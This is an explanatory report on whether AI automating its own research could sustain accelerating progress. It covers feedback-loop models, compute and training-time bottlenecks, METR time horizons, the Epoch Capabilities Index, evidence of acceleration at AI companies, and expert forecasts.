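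Slow adoption need not hold back AI capabilities while investors are willing to pay for the next model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies fund their spending largely through outside investment, not revenue. But if ordinary firms take much longer to benefit than investors expect, that investment could stop, and slow adoption would then limit capabilities as well as use.

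## Whether AI research done by AI can sustain its own acceleration

AI companies can use AI to build better AI without waiting for hospitals and factories to adopt it. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design a better machine. That machine could design a better one still, and Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

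Good's argument for an intelligence explosion leaves out a necessary premise, that AI's research ability grows faster than research gets harder. Suppose each new machine does research twice as fast as the one before, but takes three times as much research to design. The gaps between machines then grow from 12 months to 18 and then 27, so progress slows down even though, as Good said, every machine designs a better one. If each design instead takes only 1.5 times as much research as the last, the gaps shrink from 12 months to 9 and then to less than 7, and progress speeds up.

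### A loop with three links

Cunningham and colleagues built a model to show when this happens. They ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. The model is a loop with three links:

1. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable for the same training compute. When algorithmic efficiency rises 1%, capabilities rise c%.
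2. More capable systems add to research effort, which combines the work of people, AI researchers and experiments. When capabilities rise 1%, research effort rises e%.
3. More research effort improves the algorithms. The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's idea production function, r equals λ/β.

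If algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate g, capabilities grow at cg and research effort at ecg. That much growth in research effort can sustain algorithmic growth of r times ecg. Progress accelerates by itself if this is more than the g it started with, which means that

$$r \times c \times e > 1$$

If the product is exactly one, growth stays exponential. If it is below one, growth fades once outside inputs stop growing.

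The feedback loop still speeds up research when the product is below one. Suppose the product is 0.5, so each improvement leads to another half as large. If newly hired researchers improve the algorithms by 1%, the resulting AI adds another 0.5%, the next adds 0.25%, and the total approaches 2%. AI has doubled the effect of hiring, but the company must keep hiring or buying hardware to maintain the pace.

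### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. On this scale c is about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The condition becomes 1 × 6.5 × e > 1, so e must exceed about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

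To see how far current AI is from that, they compare two of Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear positive effect on programmers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 0.09 per point. The product of the three terms is then 0.56, well below one.

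The result depends heavily on r. The last column of the table shows how much research productivity would have had to rise over those 16 points for the loop to sustain itself.

| r | Smallest e that sustains acceleration | Gain needed over 16 ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 22-fold |
| 1 | 0.15 | 12-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.13 | 7.8-fold |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 5.2-fold |
| 1.9 | 0.08 | 3.7-fold |

A true fourfold gain would be enough if r were 1.9, and nobody knows r well enough to rule that out. Published estimates of algorithmic progress at the leading companies range from about 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research effort triples each year, r is between 0.8 and 2.1. Research effort may also be growing faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster and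 algorithmic progress hasn't sped up to match, r is lower now.

The value of c is the best measured of the three, since it comes from comparing the scores of many models with the compute that went into them. But using it here assumes that a given percentage improvement in algorithms raises the score as much as the same percentage increase in compute. That may be wrong if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the biggest improvements give their full benefit only at large scale.

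The evidence for e is the weakest. The fourfold figure comes from employees judging their own work with Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model's score. The figure also covers only people's work, while research effort includes experiments. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. However, the average over 16 points could understate the current e by hiding a recent rise. If the first 8 points had added nothing and the last 8 had brought the whole fourfold gain, e would now be 0.17, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that e is increasing, so their calculation is better evidence about the past two years than about the next two.

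They also suggest estimating e from spending. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, e should equal the share it spends on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number that measures how much a point of capability is worth compared with running more copies. Older estimates of that number range from 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, e would exceed 0.15 only if a company spent more than half of its research budget on running AI researchers, and no company publishes that share.

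### What the companies report about automated research

The companies' own figures show AI taking over research work quickly. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Early in 2026, AI completed about 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, and by August it completed 26%. Anthropic has also compared its models with its staff at choosing the next step in a research project. Models released in 2025 chose the better step in half of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview did so in 64% in April 2026.

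None of these figures measures how much faster algorithms improve. If a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code and AI makes that part instant, the researcher can do two-thirds more work, even though AI now writes all of the code. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the extra lines don't necessarily make the programs better.

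Self-reports are also unreliable. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, far less than Anthropic's engineers estimated. In an experiment METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The 26% figure is more useful because Anthropic tried to cover all of its model research. It divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had taken over each one. But its own models made the ratings, and it published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which kinds of work remain. Some of the remaining work is hard for AI. For example, Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days.

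### What would happen after full automation

Chan and colleagues see more potential for explosive progress than Cunningham and colleagues do because they ask what would happen once AI did all AI research. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many automated researchers. The links from algorithms to research effort then multiply to one, so whether progress accelerates depends only on r, and it does if r is above one.

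The values of r come from 2025 estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three fields of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% ranges include values below one, and the widest runs from 0.4 to 2.7.

To see how fast progress might accelerate, Chan and colleagues average the estimates, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, the idea production function implies that each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, AI would advance as much in five weeks as it does in a year today.

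This calculation assumes that r stays the same and that nothing else slows progress. The average λ is also suspiciously high. It implies that twice as many researchers would make 2.6 times as much progress, when duplicated work should keep them from making even twice as much. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about two years instead of one and a half.

A larger problem is that the estimates of r use data from years when compute was growing rapidly. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers, in which case r would be lower once compute stopped growing. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting the people who published papers, which misses people in neighbouring fields and could bias r either way. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including them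 would raise r.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. The hardware can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and in one set of research tasks, AI used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person a day. Allowing for tenfold errors in the tokens needed, they put the range at 2 million to 200 million researchers. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models. Any experiments the AI researchers ran would also compete for the same chips.

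### Whether experiments would run short of compute

AI researchers learn much of what they know by training models and seeing what happens. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research compute went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. If compute stays fixed while the number of researchers multiplies, each one can run fewer experiments.

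How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and compute. In a forum comment, Whitfill cites press figures that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which makes labour about 41% of the total. With that share, Jones and Tonetti's formula for the effect of making some tasks free implies that unlimited AI researchers would multiply research effort by 1.7 if σ is 0.5 and by 4.9 if σ is 0.75. If σ is one or more, there is no ceiling, because researchers can always find ways to learn more from the same compute.

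Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, labour and compute were substitutes, with σ above one. When they accounted for the growing size of the largest AI models, on the assumption that researchers need to test ideas near that size, labour and compute were complements, with σ below one.

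The two versions give different results because they count experiments differently. Suppose a company has enough compute for 100 experiments, each using a tenth of the compute needed to train its best model. If its best model then takes four times as much compute to train and experiments have to stay at a tenth of that, the same hardware can run only 25. More efficient algorithms don't help, since they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the final training run in the same proportion. If experiments of the original size are still informative, the company can still run 100.

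Developers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, which favours the baseline version. But some ideas work well in small tests and fail in large ones, or the reverse, as the transformer's growing advantage over older designs showed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of how far labour and compute depend on each other. Data from four companies over ten years can't settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment in which a company randomly gives some teams extra labour and others extra compute. That would be expensive, so they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of either.

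Better AI could also bring in more revenue for companies to buy compute, which would relieve the shortage. Cunningham and colleagues include this in a longer version of their condition, but expect it to work more slowly than the loop in which AI improves algorithms. A company can use a better model for research almost at once, without waiting for new chip factories.

### How long each round takes

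Before a better AI model can speed up research, a company has to train it, which can take three months or more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies training time and fixed compute as the two main obstacles to acceleration, and concludes that both would slow progress but have plausible workarounds. For example, developers can keep improving a model after its main training run instead of starting again. More efficient training also lets a company reach a given level of capability sooner, as long as it doesn't use the saving to train a larger model.

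Chan and colleagues calculate that the ninth doubling of software quality takes only about two weeks. That is impossible if each doubling needs a new three-month training run, so their tenfold speed-up depends on some doublings needing shorter runs or none.

Ord's analysis centres on the length of each round, which he calls the generation time. In the usual equations, AI improves continuously, and whenever r is above one, its capability reaches infinity at a fixed date. In reality, AI improves in steps. If every step takes at least three months, at most four fit into a year, and four finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but capability remains finite at every date.

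Growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the steps shorten quickly enough. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which computer speeds double after two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, because faster computers run digital researchers faster. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If the doublings instead took one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time would grow without limit, and speeds would not become infinite by any date.

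Ord doubts that generation times can get anywhere near zero. He thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Progress would at first be exponential at the pace of human research, then speed up as AI took over the work and shortened each generation. Once generations could get no shorter, progress would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off at a far higher plateau as improvements ran out.

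Ord's analysis also limits what Cunningham and colleagues' condition can show. A product above one today would be evidence for an explosion, but the product could later rise above one or fall below it. Whether growth ever becomes infinite depends on the entire future path, which a few years of measurement cannot reveal. The infinite case hardly matters for most purposes because, as Ord points out, a steady tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would already bring a decade of progress every year.

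### Why AI has to become both more capable and cheaper to run

AI might also fail to take over some parts of research. Choosing which problem to work on is a common example, since AI seems weaker at judging what is worth trying than at carrying it out. If people must still do part of the work, that part becomes a weak link. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli applies the task model behind Jones and Tonetti's forecasts to AI research itself, holding human researchers and compute fixed.

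He separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster while people hold up the rest. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks, but the same compute has to cover all of them, so there is less for each. Acceleration can sustain itself only if both improve quickly enough:

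$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R} > 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_C = \frac{g_\alpha}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R} > 1$$

Here $g_\nu$ is the growth rate of efficiency, $g_\alpha$ is the rate at which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks, $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The smaller of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates.

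Nobody has a list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates $g_\alpha$ from METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Based on how quickly long tasks become rarer in METR's collection, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. After removing the part of the horizon's growth that came from extra compute, he gets an $r_C$ of 3.45, well above one. For efficiency, he combines four estimates of how quickly AI becomes cheaper at a fixed level of performance. The combined rate is 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, barely higher than the 0.86 for growth in research staff, so $r_E$ is only 1.07.

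To allow for errors, Tadepalli drew each input at random from a plausible range 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. His firmer finding is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

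That rate is very uncertain. One of Tadepalli's four sources puts it at more than threefold a year, while another, which counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale, puts it at about 9% a year. How he measures research effort matters as much. He counts only staff, because his model doesn't include experimental compute. If he used the threefold yearly growth that Cunningham and colleagues assume for all research inputs, $r_E$ would fall to 0.84 and the condition would fail.

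The capability result has more room for error, but it rests on a stranger assumption, that long tasks become rarer in real research as quickly as they do among 96 test problems selected by METR. Test designers avoid problems that take people months, so real research probably contains more long tasks, and AI would take over a smaller share of the remaining work with each doubling of its horizon. That share would have to fall from 60% to about 23% before $r_C$ dropped below one.

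Tadepalli's model also leaves some work for people at every stage, so it doesn't apply after full automation. It can represent AI that chooses research directions better than any person could, but only as greater efficiency. Full automation and better choices of direction could each make progress faster than his two conditions imply.

### Spurts of growth and progress in checkable work

Even a loop that passes the test may not keep going. Suppose training a model takes 100 days of computing, and AI can improve the algorithms behind 50 of them. If it doubles the efficiency of that half, training takes 75 days. A second doubling brings it to 62.5 days and a third to about 56. The gains come quickly at first, but training can't take less than 50 days until AI or people also improve the other half. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt, and they think AI's uneven abilities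 will very likely cause some.

Other spurts end because an algorithm is nearly as good as it can be. A program that uses half of a chip's capacity can improve only twofold. Whitfill describes a third way, in which compute can stand in for labour at first but the two become harder to substitute for each other as AI labour grows. An explosion could then run for a while before fizzling out.

Spurts of progress are most likely where a computer can check the result, because AI can then try thousands of changes and keep whatever works. It is easy to check, for example, whether a change makes a model run faster. A new model design takes much more computing power to test, since its value may appear only at full scale. Early gains from automated research may therefore come mostly from the kinds of improvement that run out soonest.

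The acceleration could also be limited to tasks whose results are easy to check. AI only has to get better at improving algorithms to keep the loop going, and Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this narrow capability from the broad capabilities that most economic work requires. AI could become superhuman at programming, mathematics and some computational chemistry while hardly improving at work that no program can score. Ord doubts that present methods could master such work even with unlimited computing power.

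A narrow acceleration could become a broad one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system optimizing its benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while in use. Either discovery would help in fields where data are scarce and feedback is slow.

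## What AI progress has been measured and what forecasters expect

If AI is speeding up its own development, AI capabilities should be improving faster than they used to. The measures with the longest records for checking this are METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cyber security tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks, six times each, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. From the results it estimates the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person t hours. The fitted curve has the form

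$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{s}}$$

where h is the 50% horizon and s measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and s is one, the model completes 80% of 4-hour tasks, half of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 4 hours.

A horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, and AI usually finishes several times faster than a person. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task of that length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

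The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose to about three and a half hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the recorded times for people to complete the tasks could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also averages only the successful human attempts, and counting the failures would make horizons 28% to 47% longer. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't affect their growth rate. No one has tested whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than METR reports.

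### Why a saturated benchmark looks like a plateau

Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, which cannot exceed 100%. Epoch AI's method for the ECI assumes that the score depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where a measures how sharply scores rise as capability increases. Suppose capability rises by 14 points every year, and two benchmarks with a at 0.2 have difficulties of 140 and 168.

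| Year | Capability | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 12% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 144 | 69% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 158 | 97% | 12% |
| 3 | 172 | 99.8% | 69% |

Anyone who followed only the easier benchmark would see a huge gain in the first year and almost none in the third, and might conclude that progress had stopped. On the harder one, AI would seem to make no progress for a year and then improve sharply. Something similar happened on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems, where the best model scored about 5% in July 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems in between. Faulty questions can also create a false plateau, because models that answer them correctly still lose marks.

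Epoch AI created the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) because models kept scoring near the maximum on existing benchmarks. Epoch uses at least four scores for each model, drawn from more than three dozen benchmarks, and estimates the model capabilities and benchmark difficulties that best fit all the scores. The index can then compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models took both tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to the website Globaia, and earlier scores can shift by a few points whenever Epoch recalculates the index.

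Combining benchmarks doesn't fully solve the problem. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does, so none can establish whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling. This is a good reason not to treat a straight line on the ECI as proof that ability itself grows steadily. The index can still show a change of pace on its own scale, and the evidence is stronger if a measure built differently also changes pace at about the same time.

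### Faster since 2024 and steady since then

The table gives METR's 50% horizons and Epoch's scores. The horizons for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent estimates by up to 20%.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 150 |
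| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 155 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | Not listed |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week | 167 |

METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from a new collection that includes much longer tasks. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from that update, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

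According to METR figures cited by Poleg, horizons have doubled about every 188 days over the whole record and every 129 days since 2023. In January, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and Faisal gives about 3.6 months (roughly 110 days) for the November update. These estimates show that the pace increased around 2024, but they show no clear change since then.

The ECI has also begun rising faster. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, and found that METR's horizons began growing 40% faster that October. The exact date is uncertain because few models set a new record in any one year.

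GPT-6 Astra's score is a small test of whether the new pace has held. Epoch fitted its trend to record-setting models released up to June 2026. Extended to early September, the trend line reached 165.3, with a 90% range of 162 to 170.8 for the next record. Astra scored 167. This is only one model, but its score is close to what a steady trend predicts, and a plateau would have produced a lower one.

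The gains are much smaller on tasks whose answers no program can check. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A long time horizon therefore shows that AI can finish long programming tasks, but not whether it can decide which ones are worth doing.

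### Signs of acceleration inside Anthropic

Public models can lag behind the models companies use internally. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI by October 2026. Employees using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, so even if they were right, most of that gain did not turn into faster progress.

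The acceleration is hard to see without counting unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in the pace of progress. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025 (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026), only slightly faster than Epoch's 14.

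The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that part of Anthropic's gain may come from catching up with its rivals. He cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. An acceleration at Anthropic is likely, but its size and cause are much less certain.

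### What happens on real research tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while real work usually depends on other people and on knowledge of earlier projects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported how often the company's coding agents completed real research tasks of different lengths. Naam read the figures from January to July as roughly flat, which would mean that better benchmark scores had hardly helped with research.

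In OpenAI's newer figures, reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) repeats OpenAI's caveat that part of the gain may have come from researchers changing which tasks they gave to agents. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

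Naam still thinks progress on real work is much slower than the benchmarks suggest. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's benchmark gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

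Whether progress looks slow depends largely on the reliability one asks for. METR's curve, drawn through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, gives these rough horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those used to fit it. Still, they suggest that OpenAI's agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

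Some of the gap in length arises because METR times people who are new to each project. Naam notes that an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would explain most of a 33-fold gap and leave a factor of about three for the messiness of real work.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that scaling had hit a wall. OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved less than the company hoped, and its former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that gains from scaling up the main training run had levelled off. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scored 137.6 on the ECI, five points below o1, a reasoning model released two months earlier. One method was giving disappointing returns, as reported, but AI had not stopped improving. Even GPT-4.5 scored almost nine points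 above GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released nine months before it.

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's benchmark scores. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for a test of competition mathematics. Forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% by June 2022, but it scored 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier tournaments) gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-standard results in July 2025.

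Predictions about whole jobs have more often been too optimistic. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists. Unlike benchmarks, jobs include many tasks that nobody has defined in a way that can be scored.

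In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. The group graded the scenario early in 2026 and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can do by more than a hundredfold. But Mowshowitz considers the near doubling of Anthropic's research pace to be several months ahead of the scenario. These assessments can all be right, because a company can speed up its research with agents that still fail at many long tasks.

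Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* called it very unlikely that AI would multiply the speed of progress by 2 and eventually by 100 within a few years. METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to 2 and far below 100. Some people who expected AI to help research also underestimated the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

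### Current forecasts

The forecasts in the table are medians, so each forecaster thinks the event is as likely to come before the date as after it.

| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes a conversation test, a test of ambiguous sentences and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
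| Metaculus users, July 2026 | General AI: one system passes a harder conversation test and tests of knowledge and programming, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| FRI superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| FRI experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had expected his milestone in late 2029. The AI Futures Project moved its dates partly because it adopted METR's larger set of tasks and added results from new models. A forecast that moves by more than a year in one quarter is very sensitive to recent data. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, had about 1,800 forecasters on the easier question and 1,900 on the harder one.

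FRI's dates are earlier than an unconditional forecast would be because they assume that most of the panel will agree that AI of this kind exists before 2100. Its experts gave that a median chance of 80%. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%, so the unconditional median is later than 2050. Based on recent benchmark results, FRI itself thinks the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

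METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a 2025 pilot study, asked experts and superforecasters about the speed of research rather than a level of ability. They typically gave much less than an even chance that research would accelerate threefold before 2030, so that three years of progress would take one. The estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration for Anthropic is well below that threshold, but it came within about a year of the study.

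### Definitions and beliefs about limits

On Metaculus, where much the same community answers both questions, changing the definition moved the forecast date by about four years. Kokotajlo and FRI's experts are about 22 years apart, but they are forecasting such different events that both could be right. AI could replace a company's programmers in 2028 and still be worse than a good lawyer or head teacher in 2045. OpenAI's claims show how loose a definition can be. In September, the company said it had an automated research intern that could do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, its agents completed only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks.

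Different definitions don't account for the whole gap. Anyone who expects automated programmers in 2028 and FRI's version of AGI in 2050 has to believe that something will slow AI down for two decades. Skill at checkable tasks might not carry over to judgement, or compute might run short before AI can sustain its own progress. The AI Futures Project expects automated programming to speed up AI research enough to overcome such obstacles, so it doesn't forecast a long wait. A single set of forecasts covering all of these events would show how many years each belief adds, but no group has published one.

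The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He argues that companies could rapidly increase the compute used to train models to reason while it was a small part of the total, but that each further tenfold increase now costs about as much as scaling up the whole training run. If he is right and progress falls back to the 6 points a year of the period before reasoning models, the slowdown should be visible in the ECI by early 2028. Epoch's trend reaches about 170 at the start of 2027 and, at 14 points a year, 184 a year later. At 6 points a year, the best score would instead be about 176. That 8-point gap is about twice the shortfall that Epoch treats as ordinary variation.
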